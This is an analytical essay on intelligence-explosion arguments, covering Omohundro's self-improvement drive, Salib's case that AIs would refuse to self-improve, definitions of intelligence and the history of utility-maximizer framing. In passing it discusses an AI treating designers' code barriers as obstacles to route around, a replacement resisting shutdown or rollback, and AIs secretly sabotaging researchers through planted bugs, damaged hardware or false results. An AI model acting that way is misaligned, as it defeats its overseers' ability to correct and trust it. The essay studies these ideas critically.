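His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can spend tonight playing and win a few games, or it can spend the night making its search for moves twice as efficient and win more games every night afterwards. The robot improves itself to win more games, even though it doesn't value intelligence for its own sake.

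Omohundro also describes how a machine would improve itself. It would first rebalance its resources, for example by changing how it divides its hardware between memory and processing. Someone designing a human body faces the same problem in dividing space between the heart and lungs. If a slightly bigger heart would help the body more than slightly bigger lungs, the designer should move space from the lungs to the heart until a little more of either would help equally. After rebalancing, the machine would look for better algorithms. Omohundro expected it to find optimizations too complicated for any human programmer, such as keeping data compressed in main memory and unpacking it only in the small, fast memory next to the processor.

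In his 2007 talk, Omohundro derives all this from expected utility. He describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility", so a system that wastes less produces more of whatever it values. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) instead starts from systems that merely seek goals and argues that they will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The paper introduces utility functions only after making this argument.

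Omohundro (2009) did not think self-improvement would be easy to counteract. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, he considers designers who block a system's access to its own code. He says that if changing the code would serve the system's goals, the system will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If the designers give it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build other agents to do the work instead. He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and points out that people were then spending $8 billion a year on improving themselves.

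Omohundro's example is people who buy self-help books. They are not expected-utility maximizers, and he says that economic theory describes human behaviour badly. His example therefore suggests that a drive to improve requires much less than the full theory. The diner whose preferences among pizzas were circular, for instance, could still want to become a better cook. An agent needs a goal that extends some way into the future, a rough idea of what a change would do, and a tendency to act on that idea.

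Expected utility theory adds a precise test for whether an improvement is worth its risks and the resources it requires, and an agent that follows the theory will make every improvement that passes. Maximizing expected utility therefore gives an agent a motive to make improvements, but an agent can also have that motive without being a maximizer.

### Patience, deadlines and limited aims

"Almost any goal" allows exceptions. A machine whose only aim is to use as little electricity as possible may do best by switching itself off. Omohundro accepted such exceptions, saying in 2007 that agents would follow the drives unless they had an explicit payoff for not doing so. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom later defended a similar view, the "instrumental convergence thesis", that a few goals are useful for achieving almost any other.

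Critics think the exceptions are much more common than that. They argue that intelligence is only a potential, and that a system has no reason to use all of it unless its goal provides one. Suppose a machine's goal is to get a certain boulder into the sea, with no deadline. It could build a crane, or it could do nothing and let the river carry the boulder down over ten thousand years. Doing nothing looks stupid to us because we are impatient, but the machine has no reason to hurry, let alone to redesign itself, unless its goal favors speed.

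One reply is that waiting is risky. If the machine or the boulder has a one in a thousand chance each year of being destroyed, the chance that both survive ten thousand years is less than one in twenty thousand. A maximizer would therefore use the crane even if it had no preference for finishing early. Another reply is that people build machines to get things done, so although a program that waits for the river is possible, nobody would pay for it.

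These replies show why a machine would want to finish the job soon, but not that it would want to become more intelligent first. If an ordinary crane can do the job this afternoon, the machine would waste time by redesigning itself. Its drive to improve itself is strong only when its goal is large or open-ended and it has a long time to work on it. A machine that has to find a faster chip design by March might spend a week improving its software, but it would not start building a factory.

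Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the more basic objection that algorithms for solving particular problems have no meaning outside the search space people defined for them. A chess program searches through chess moves, and "rewrite the chess program" is not a chess move, so the program will never evaluate it, however much computing power it has. This is true of chess programs, and Omohundro was wrong if he meant that any chess program would start improving itself once it was powerful enough. But the objection doesn't apply to an agent that can already write and run code, because its search space includes changes to its own software. It also doesn't apply to a program that people have set to work on AI design.

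The claim that any rational system will want to improve itself is too strong, but an agent with a large goal, plenty of time and the ability to change itself will usually have a reason to do so. Omohundro's argument doesn't settle whether people will build many such agents.

### An upgrade that might change the goal

Even an agent with a large goal and plenty of time may have a reason not to build a better machine. Omohundro warned that if a system's change to itself subtly altered its goals, the system might behave very badly from then on, by its present standards. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before making any change.

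Suppose an agent has 10 years left and produces 10 units a year of what it values. It can instead spend the first year on an upgrade that doubles its output. The upgraded agent keeps the same goal with probability p. Otherwise it pursues a different goal and produces nothing that the original agent values.

- Without the upgrade, it produces 10 × 10 = 100 units.
- With the upgrade, the expected output is p × 20 × 9 = 180p units.

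The agent upgrades only if 180p is more than 100, so p must be above about 0.56. If p is 0.5, a maximizer turns down a change that would certainly make it twice as capable.

The threshold depends on how much time is left and how big the improvement is. With three years left, p must exceed 0.75. With two years left, even a perfectly safe upgrade only breaks even. With ten years left, a p of 0.12 would be enough if the upgrade multiplied output by ten instead of two.

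The agent can also work on making the upgrade safer. Suppose p is 0.5, but another year of work would raise it to 0.9. The agent would then have eight years left at double output, for an expected 0.9 × 160 = 144 units, compared with 100 if it stays as it is and an expected 90 if it upgrades at once. So it takes the extra year, and each generation takes two years instead of one, which means that maximizing expected utility slows the explosion in this case.

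The agent's owners may be more willing to upgrade than the agent is. If the upgrade fails, they can perhaps switch the new machine off and restore the old one, losing only one of the ten years of production. Failure is then worth 90 units to them instead of nothing, so they should go ahead whenever p is more than about 0.11. This assumes that they notice the failure and that the new machine lets them switch it off. If both conditions hold, the motives of ordinary people push the process along faster than the machine's own motive would.

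Maximizers sometimes take large risks with their goals. If an agent can upgrade repeatedly, and each upgrade takes a year, doubles its output and has a 0.9 probability of preserving its goal, the best plan is to upgrade for eight years and produce for two. The expected output is about 2,200 units, but the agent has only a 43 per cent chance of still having its original goal at the end. A more risk-averse agent would stop upgrading much earlier. How utility theory affects the speed of self-improvement therefore depends on how safe the upgrades are and how much they increase output.

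In 2003, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the "Gödel machine", which starts with a utility function and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what it knows of its environment. Part of its program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches, but only after it has proved that making the change now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

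To make the upgrade in the example, a Gödel machine would have to prove that 180p is more than 100. Nine successes in ten trials would not be enough unless its axioms included a rule for inferring probabilities from trials. If it never found a proof, it would keep running its original code. Engineers seldom have such proofs. They try a change, measure the result and keep whatever works, which is riskier but much quicker. Chalmers (2010) mentions Gödel machines as a theoretical example of self-improvement below the human level, but notes that nobody had implemented one and that reaching AI this way faced large practical obstacles. The design that follows expected utility theory most strictly may therefore be one of the slowest to improve.

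### Salib's reluctant machines

The law professor Peter Salib turned this risk into an argument that advanced AI would usually refuse to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens people. A system can combine any level of ability with any goal. Most goals give it a reason to seek resources and protect itself. And nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable system shares its maker's goals, which is the problem of "alignment". (Salib says that his talk of what AIs fear or want can be taken as a metaphor, since he needs only that they act as if they did.)

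In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The first AI discovers its mistake when the steel collector starts taking apart the first AI's hardware.

Copying the goal doesn't solve the problem. If the first AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, giving the second AI the same goal makes it a competitor. Linking both to the same reward doesn't help either, because a system may learn to value something that merely went along with reward in training. One AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where chests outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Salib suggests that a paperclip machine might similarly come to value bending metal, while its more efficient successor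 might come to value casting it. By the first machine's values, the second would be a disaster, however many paperclips it made. The first machine also couldn't simply copy its real goals to the second, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it cannot interpret.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. He expects it to recognize the danger first, because that requires understanding only that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Improving itself also requires advanced research, and aligning the result requires finding one of the rare improvements that preserve its goals. People seem to show the same order, since most can follow the argument for danger, few can build better AI,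 and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, at least if AIs get to decide.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, but Salib thinks Gans assumed too much. In Gans's model, an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in gaining power, and it cannot solve alignment.

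Commenters on the shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, replied that many improvements are unlikely to change a system's goals. An AI could move to faster processors, add memory, attach a search engine, or make copies of itself that do one job and then delete themselves. After enough small improvements, it might be clever enough to prove that a larger one was safe. If an upgrade in the example takes one month, raises output by a fifth and has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the expected output is about 118 units instead of 100, so the agent should take it.

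Salib agreed that such changes are less dangerous, but thought they were also less likely to transform what a system can do. Another commenter suggested making changes gradually and keeping backups. Salib answered that once a system's goals had changed, it would not want to go back. That answer is good if the upgraded system controls the backups, but weaker if something else does. Nothing in the exchange refutes his argument as it applies to large, poorly understood changes. How far a machine could get with small, safe ones depends on the returns to improvement, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on that.

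A bigger problem for Salib's conclusion is that people are doing the improving. He recognizes this, and suggests that a few capable AIs might stop us by planting bugs in researchers' code, damaging their hardware or producing false results. Sabotage requires much more than reluctance, because a machine would have to oppose its owners in secret for as long as they kept trying. Salib mentions that GPT-4 could explain the argument for danger and apply it to AIs that build other AIs, but a system that can explain a danger when asked may still agree to help build its successor.

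Salib makes an exception for the kind of program that the engineers had. A narrow AI built to improve AI might do so superbly without any awareness of its own situation, as a chess engine plays chess. He calls this possibility extremely dangerous, though he says it would not really be self-improvement, since people would be in charge. An intelligence explosion could happen whether or not the process counts as self-improvement.

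### Explosions that need a willing machine

In Good's early accounts of the intelligence explosion, and in Vinge's and Solomonoff's, people supply the motive for building better machines. This is still true if people start an automatic loop of improvement and leave it running, so even a very fast software explosion could happen without any machine wanting to build a better one.

An intelligence explosion requires the machine to have its own motive for improvement when nobody else has one, as when the explosion begins after the owners have refused to allow it or continues in secret after they think they have stopped it. Omohundro's argument supports this version, which is probably the most frightening one. Even here, the machine needs only a lasting goal and some understanding of how to pursue it. It could rank some outcomes inconsistently, or be unable to rank others at all, and still get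 around a barrier between it and a faster processor.

Salib's argument also assumes a machine with lasting goals, since a system must care what happens after its replacement takes over before it can object to being replaced. If researchers found that advanced AI systems never have such goals, unwanted intelligence explosions would become much less likely. But people who want a better machine, or fear that somebody else will get one first, would have as much reason to continue as before, and their machines would have no reason to refuse to help.

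## Whether the word intelligence already assumes goals

The wishes of owners and machines explain why somebody uses a skill at design, but a defender of the link with utility theory can answer that the skill itself already involves goals. Calling one machine more intelligent than another may simply mean that it achieves its goals better. If so, each machine in a series of ever more intelligent machines is better at achieving its goals than the last, and Good did not need to mention utility because the word "intelligence" already implied it.

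Some later writers do define intelligence in terms of goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions and found that many describe an individual who succeeds at something in partly unknown surroundings. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In 2012, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this sense of the word to discuss the intelligence explosion.

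### Three definitions

Good defined "ultraintelligent machine" but did not define intelligence. His definition compares a machine with people at each intellectual activity, without using a total score or mentioning goals. It still needs a standard for each activity, because one design can be better than another only by some measure, such as speed or cost.

Legg and Hutter's definition gives every agent a single number:

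Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities of its answers.
- E is the set of all such environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
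- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

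The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of computer. Changing the weights could therefore reverse the ranking of a machine that excels at simple puzzles and one that excels at chip design.

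V is an expected utility, with total reward as the utility. The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Hutter named AIXI, always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. But if we accept the definition, the most intelligent agent possible is an expected-utility maximizer. This is the best evidence that utility theory was part of the argument from the start.

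Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. The score is calculated by finding the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. Suppose a chip has 1,024 possible layouts, ranked by speed. A tool that finds the fastest layout scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 layouts is that fast and 2^10 = 1,024. A tool that finds only the fourth fastest scores 8 bits, because four layouts, or 1 in 256, are at least as fast.

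This calculation uses the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. The walker's two sets of numbers ranked her outcomes identically, so they would give the same score in bits, although they led to opposite advice about the umbrella. Yudkowsky uses a utility function only to judge how good a plan is when its results are uncertain.

### Good's argument under each definition

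By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines, because design is one of the intellectual activities the definition covers. His argument still depends on unstated premises about whether this ability is used, how large the gains are and how much time passes between them.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, high intelligence no longer guarantees skill at design. Designing a processor is one environment among the infinitely many that count toward a machine's score. If the shortest description of that environment takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 1 in 10^301, so doing the job well or badly would have almost no effect on the score. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They also wonder whether people would score much higher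 than some machine-learning algorithms. A machine could therefore outscore every human and still be unable to design its successor. Anyone who uses this scale to argue for an intelligence explosion needs the further empirical claim that machines with high scores are good at design.

The definition does narrow the gap between what a machine could do and what it would do. V is the reward an agent is expected to earn, so a machine that could design better processors but never does earns nothing in an environment that rewards those designs. A machine that scores well in that environment does produce them. Good's premise that somebody uses the machine's ability then becomes the premise that somebody rewards it for designing, which a firm that wants better machines has good reason to do.

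If intelligence means optimization power, Good's argument depends on whose ranking of outcomes we use. If the engineers' ranking puts better machines at the top, a more powerful system comes closer to giving them such machines. If we use the machine's own ranking, a more powerful machine gets more of what it prefers, but it builds a better successor only if a successor serves those preferences. Good's argument would then need something like Omohundro's claim that improvement helps with almost any goal. So reading the machine's preferences into "intelligence" adds a premise Good could do without and doesn't strengthen his argument.

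A high score in bits may also have little to do with design. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now get far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but he is no cleverer. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a forum post, extends the point to politics, where power comes more from authority and trust than from brilliant scheming. Another commenter proposed the task of writing ten million binary digits with every digit the same as its neighbours. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce it. A file of the same length that plays a pleasant song scores less, because many more such files exist, but it is much harder to write.

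Yudkowsky replied that the digits look easy only because we see the short program at once. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields without using too many resources, rather than equating it with raw bits. Natural selection has produced remarkable designs, but he thinks human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would have done far better. He admits that he has no good formula for efficiency and may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

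In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post from the same series, Yudkowsky discusses an alternative suggested by Hanson, a production function that gives a system's output at a task based on its inputs and features. Yudkowsky objected that this gives no way to compare whole minds with different aims, and that economists value inputs by market prices, which somebody has to set. These are real problems for a general definition of intelligence, but they matter less for an intelligence explosion, where the task is to design the next designer and the inputs are things like chips, software and time. Good's argument works with a production function of this kind, which contains no preferences apart from the standard for a good design.

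### Scoring by preferences and having them

A ranking of outcomes can be a standard that an observer uses to score a machine, or it can be part of what makes the machine act. We can tell which by changing the ranking. Changing an observer's standard changes only the machine's score, whereas changing a preference that the machine acts on changes what it does.

Legg and Hutter describe a game that illustrates this. Somebody tosses two coins, and the player keeps them if they correctly guess the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. A program that always prints "1" therefore earns the highest possible expected reward, without wanting the money or having any beliefs about coins. If the organizer started paying for wrong guesses instead, the program would still print "1", although "0" would now pay three times in four.

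Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is to maximize its reward, but their formula puts no limits on how the agent works inside and gives a score even to an agent that acts at random. They allow that something with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but set this case aside because, they argue, such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This argument overlooks machines with owners. An engineer can see what a design program can do by giving it a specification, even if the program has no objective of its own.

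A high score does not prove that something has preferences either. According to the principle of least action in physics, a planet follows a path that, roughly speaking, minimizes a quantity called the action. If all conceivable paths are ranked by their action, the planet's path is always among the tiny fraction with the lowest values, which would give it a high score. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether this made the principle infinitely intelligent.

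One answer is already in the post, where Yudkowsky would credit a system with preferences only if doing so predicts its behaviour better than a description without them. We can predict a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it wants heads, and we can predict a planet's path from the equations of motion. Describing a machine's goal is useful in cases like Deep Blue's, where it lets us predict the result but not the moves. He accepts that this test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain mechanically, without mentioning what the person wants. A machine's ability to design a faster processor doesn't depend on the observer, even though whether it counts as having preferences may.

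Yudkowsky did not define intelligence in terms of utility functions. He considered measuring it by the average utility a system achieves but rejected the idea, partly because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five changes the average but not the preferences. He also wanted to recognize intelligence by observation, so he did not want to start by assuming that a system has "any utility function at all".

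Three examples show how far the two kinds of ranking can come apart.

A chess program ranks positions and chooses its moves by that ranking. If a programmer reversed the ranking, the program would play to lose. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore cite chess programs as machines that reshape the world according to their preferences. But the program ranks only chess positions, and however well it plays, it gets no better at designing chess programs.

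Engineers choose the ranking that a chip-design tool uses for each run. Suppose the tool prints the fastest of 1,024 layouts, and this layout is also the 256th coolest. The tool scores 10 bits by speed but only 2 by heat, because a quarter of the layouts run at least as cool. It has done the same thing whichever score the engineers think matters.

The members of a research group often have different goals from the funder who judges their work. The funder wants a faster chip, while one member wants a promotion, another wants to prove a colleague wrong, and a third wants to be home by six. When they vote on what to do next, the majority may even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group may still design the fastest chip in the world, and so score very well on the funder's ranking without having a consistent ranking of its own.

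### Whether intelligence is one quantity

One objection to comparing scores is that no single quantity called intelligence exists. Psychologists disagree about whether one exists even in people. Legg and Hutter recount that Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities and J. P. Guilford proposed 120 categories. But Charles Spearman found that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and he attributed this to a general factor, g. That correlation need not hold among machines. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else.

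Chalmers answers by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself. A system's G′ is the highest level of G among the systems it can create. G is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more of it than we have, and if a system with, say, 10 per cent more G than another always has at least 10 per cent more G′. If G rises by 10 per cent each generation, it then takes 49 generations to increase a hundredfold.

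He also needs a capacity H that we care about, such as skill at science, and a link between G and H. The link can be loose, as long as a high enough level of G brings any given level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations instead of 49. The designers don't need to have H themselves if they can create systems that do. For instance, a machine could be good at designing happy machines without being happy itself.

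Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, credits Chalmers with showing that intelligence can be a "grab-bag" of capabilities as long as technology can keep raising some of the important ones. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, narrows the requirement further, to only the abilities involved in increasing intelligence. It adds that the system must be motivated to increase its own intelligence, but this is true only if nobody else is asking for the improvement.

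This reply answers the objection as stated, but the same objection can be raised about skill at designing AI. That skill may be a mixture of inventing algorithms, writing code, laying out circuits and judging which experiments are worth running, and a gain in one need not help with the others. Chalmers can still use a single number, because G′ measures the whole mixture by the best system it produces. But that number may stop rising if one ingredient lags behind, and naming it does not guarantee any particular returns to improvement. Design skill could also explode without other abilities improving much. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and regards how strongly the abilities are linked as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them would rise together to make the result interesting.

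The ambiguity of "intelligence" is a bigger problem for the argument that AI threatens human survival than for the argument that an intelligence explosion could occur. Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish two meanings of the word in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape our control requires general intelligence, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. If they are right, the two claims cannot be combined. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. The argument for an explosion in design skill doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires no claim about which goals the machines could have.

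### What remains of the hidden assumption

The claim that the word "intelligence" already assumes goals is partly right. Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including planning and pursuing an aim through setbacks, so it must be able to pursue goals. Design may require the same abilities if it takes months of research. But the machine need not have lasting goals of its own, just as a barrister can argue either side of a case without caring which side wins.

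The ability to pursue goals also does not require a consistent utility function. Legg and Hutter's definition ties intelligence to maximization only at the top of the scale, where AIXI is, and any machine people build will be below that. Such a machine could make inconsistent choices, lose some reward as a result, and still design far better than people do. Some people argue that very capable agents would increasingly act like maximizers, but those arguments are about agents and do not follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

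Goertzel's position shows that someone can expect a rapid Singularity without assuming that every AI maximizes reward. He objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of reward-maximizing AI as dangers of AI in general, and he discusses sympathetically a rival view, "open-ended intelligence", which centres on self-organization instead of reward. He still expects the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming Singularity to be significantly shorter than the 16 years that Kurzweil predicts.

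## How expected-utility agents entered the argument

The definitions that tie intelligence to maximization date from the 2000s, but people worried about what machines would aim at much earlier. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that people cannot interrupt once they have started them. He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. The danger he described arises because the machine acts faster than people can react, even if it is no cleverer than its makers and never builds another machine.

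In 1984, Marvin Minsky connected this worry with self-improvement in a passage reproduced in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). He wrote that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we risk discovering too late that it has misread our goals. He thought the ultimate risk would come from goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. But he did not use utility theory, and he denied that people have the well-defined wishes it would assign to them, writing that "our goals themselves are ambiguous."

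Burden places the turn to decision theory in the 2000s and links it to a wider trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents that maximize expected value. That trend had started by 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook presented the whole field as the design of rational agents. The idea of AI systems as maximizers therefore had a source in ordinary AI research, separate from any expectation of runaway improvement.

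For this period, Burden focuses mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky is the better case for studying how the two ideas came together, because he was the most enthusiastic defender of an explosion in the 1990s and wrote down his views on goals at the time.

### Yudkowsky's machine without goals, 1996 to 1999

Yudkowsky found the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's story "True Names". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls reading a sentence there about a point in history where extrapolation breaks down, and deciding at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring Into The Singularity". In his 1996 announcement of the essay, he said it included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

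He had an argument for this by 1997, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs with some embarrassment. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome has a utility of zero, and that possibility drops out of any calculation of expected utility. If u is the probability that life has a meaning, and V is what an act is worth in that case, then

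EU(act) = u × V(act) + (1 − u) × 0

Suppose that if life has a meaning, building a superintelligence is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth 100, and that if life has no meaning, both are worth 0. If the probability that life has a meaning is 1 per cent, the expected utilities are 10 and 1. If it is 99 per cent, they are 990 and 99. Building is ten times better in both cases, so we can act as if life has a meaning. Yudkowsky thought we needed a superintelligence to tell us what that meaning is, because philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years.

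He also assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would then do it. On this view, nobody had to give the machine a morality, and if it wiped out humanity, that would be either right or no worse than anything else.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that zero has no special role in this argument. If every outcome were worth 100, that case would still have no effect on the decision. He had been thinking of utility as an absolute amount of worth in each outcome, whereas a utility function represents only how strongly an agent favours some outcomes over others. In 1997, he was therefore using expected utility as a reason for people to build a superintelligence, not to work out how quickly the machine would improve.

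He then put the same argument inside the machine. In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced a half-finished draft of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long document on how to design an AI that enhances itself. In a mailing-list post to Bostrom the following February, Yudkowsky explained how such a machine could begin with no goals at all:

1. The machine considers two possibilities: some goal has value, or no goal does.
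2. If no goal has value, all choices are equally good, so this possibility cannot affect which choice is best.
3. The machine can therefore act as if there is a valuable goal, G, although it does not yet know what G is.
4. Thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, so the machine now has something to do, which is to think about G.

A machine that wants to think about G has a reason to become better at thinking. This resembles Omohundro's later argument for a drive to self-improve, except that Omohundro's machine already has a goal.

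Dan Fabulich, a member of the mailing list, saw the main weakness. He objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999) that "objective meaning" and "no meaning" are not the only possibilities, because his own goals were real and had value to him without having value to anyone else. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the machine need only assume that one option in each choice is "most correct", and that readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. This answers Fabulich, but if the machine looks only for what is most correct to itself, we have no reason to expect that the answer will be good for people.

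Bostrom suggested giving the machine respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If an objective morality existed, a clever enough machine would discover it and change its values anyway. Yudkowsky said he could accept that outcome, but he preferred explaining goals to the machine over protecting them with code it could not modify. He feared the machine might go insane if the goals its designers imposed conflicted with those it reached by reasoning.

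The next day Yudkowsky went further and wrote that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period." He considered goals an inessential feature of human minds. He argued that choices depend on what a mind knows, so they change as it becomes more intelligent, and he called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera". A day later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared two AIs with almost the same design. One, which he attributed to Bostrom, started with the fixed goal of maximizing joy. The other, his own, had only the interim system.

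Five months earlier he had predicted that the Singularity would follow the first superhuman intelligence within an hour to a year. So the person on the list most confident of a fast takeoff also rejected the idea of a superintelligence with a fixed utility function, and his confidence cannot have come from that idea.

Yudkowsky's machine could be called a maximizer, since it used the expected-utility formula to weigh probabilities and values, and a maximizer can be uncertain about what is valuable. But he expected the machine's values to change as it learned, and he doubted that a mature superintelligence would keep a goal system at all. He also had separate reasons for expecting rapid progress: faster computers design still faster ones, and technology that improves intelligence accelerates its own progress.

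### How he came to utility functions

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a path from a compiler that optimizes itself to "Transcendence", with a target date of 2010. In May 2000, Yudkowsky published a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", about "seed" AI, which can understand and rewrite its own source code.

In the same year, Yudkowsky noticed what seemed to be a small flaw. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that he realized some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, would probably prefer not to die. People with such preferences had a reason to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support one that respected their wishes. So he began working on a fallback morality for the machine to follow if it found that nothing was objectively right.

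Yudkowsky warns that his memory of this period is unreliable and that he can't bear to reread his old work, but a post he wrote in September 2000 supports him on this point. In it, he said that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed one could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life".

Later that month, Yudkowsky's *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000) described an AI that treats everything it does, from playing chess to optimizing itself, as a step towards one ultimate goal, "Friendliness". He had now given the self-improving machine a goal of its own, four years after his first essay on self-improvement.

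In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky analysed how to design an AI whose goals would make it benevolent, and how its psychology was likely to differ from ours. In a passage that Burden quotes, he says that the first self-modifying AI beyond the human level would have at least the potential for nearly absolute power, as a direct consequence of how fast it could improve itself. He takes that speed as a premise, and then asks how far a Friendly AI would choose to use the power.

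That order helps explain why goals became so important to him. If machines improve over centuries, people have time to notice and correct wrong goals, but if the improvement takes a week, the goals have to be right at the start. People who expected a fast takeoff therefore had a reason to want an exact theory of a machine's goals, and decision theory offered one.

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2002 he was still using the human mind as his starting point for thinking about AI, even though he thought he had stopped. He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he never finished, about a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thinking or evolving. Until then he had seen intelligence and natural selection as opposites. This third example helped him see that each was what he called an "optimization process", one that squeezes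 the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

He now pictured a mind as a model that connects possible actions to outcomes, together with a utility function over those outcomes. The same machine with a different utility function would produce a different future. He also saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. That is a plausible result for a machine built only on the premise that some unknown goal is worth achieving, because it could keep gathering tools without ever finding a goal to use them for.

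Yudkowsky is not sure which year this happened, but it was after the 2002 draft. By 2004 he was proposing that an AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster.

Burden's dating therefore fits Yudkowsky well, though his first work on Friendly AI came before he fully adopted utility functions. It is a little late for Bostrom, who in 1998 had already described a superintelligence devoted to park benches.

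Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an explosion changed too. On his website, he says the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and he explains the idea with Good's argument about an AI that rewrites itself. His new view of goals changed what he thought an unplanned superintelligence would do to us, but it doesn't seem to have supplied his new reasons for expecting an explosion. His later paper on the subject is about the returns to improvement, and he treats claims about an AI's utility function separately.

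### AIXI and the paperclip maximizer

In 2000, Hutter introduced AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI considers every program that could have produced all its observations so far and, like that scale, gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action that maximizes expected reward, assuming that it will choose its later actions the same way.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, and the right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is right. Otherwise, each button gives nothing. The left button has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right button 0.6, so AIXI presses the left one.

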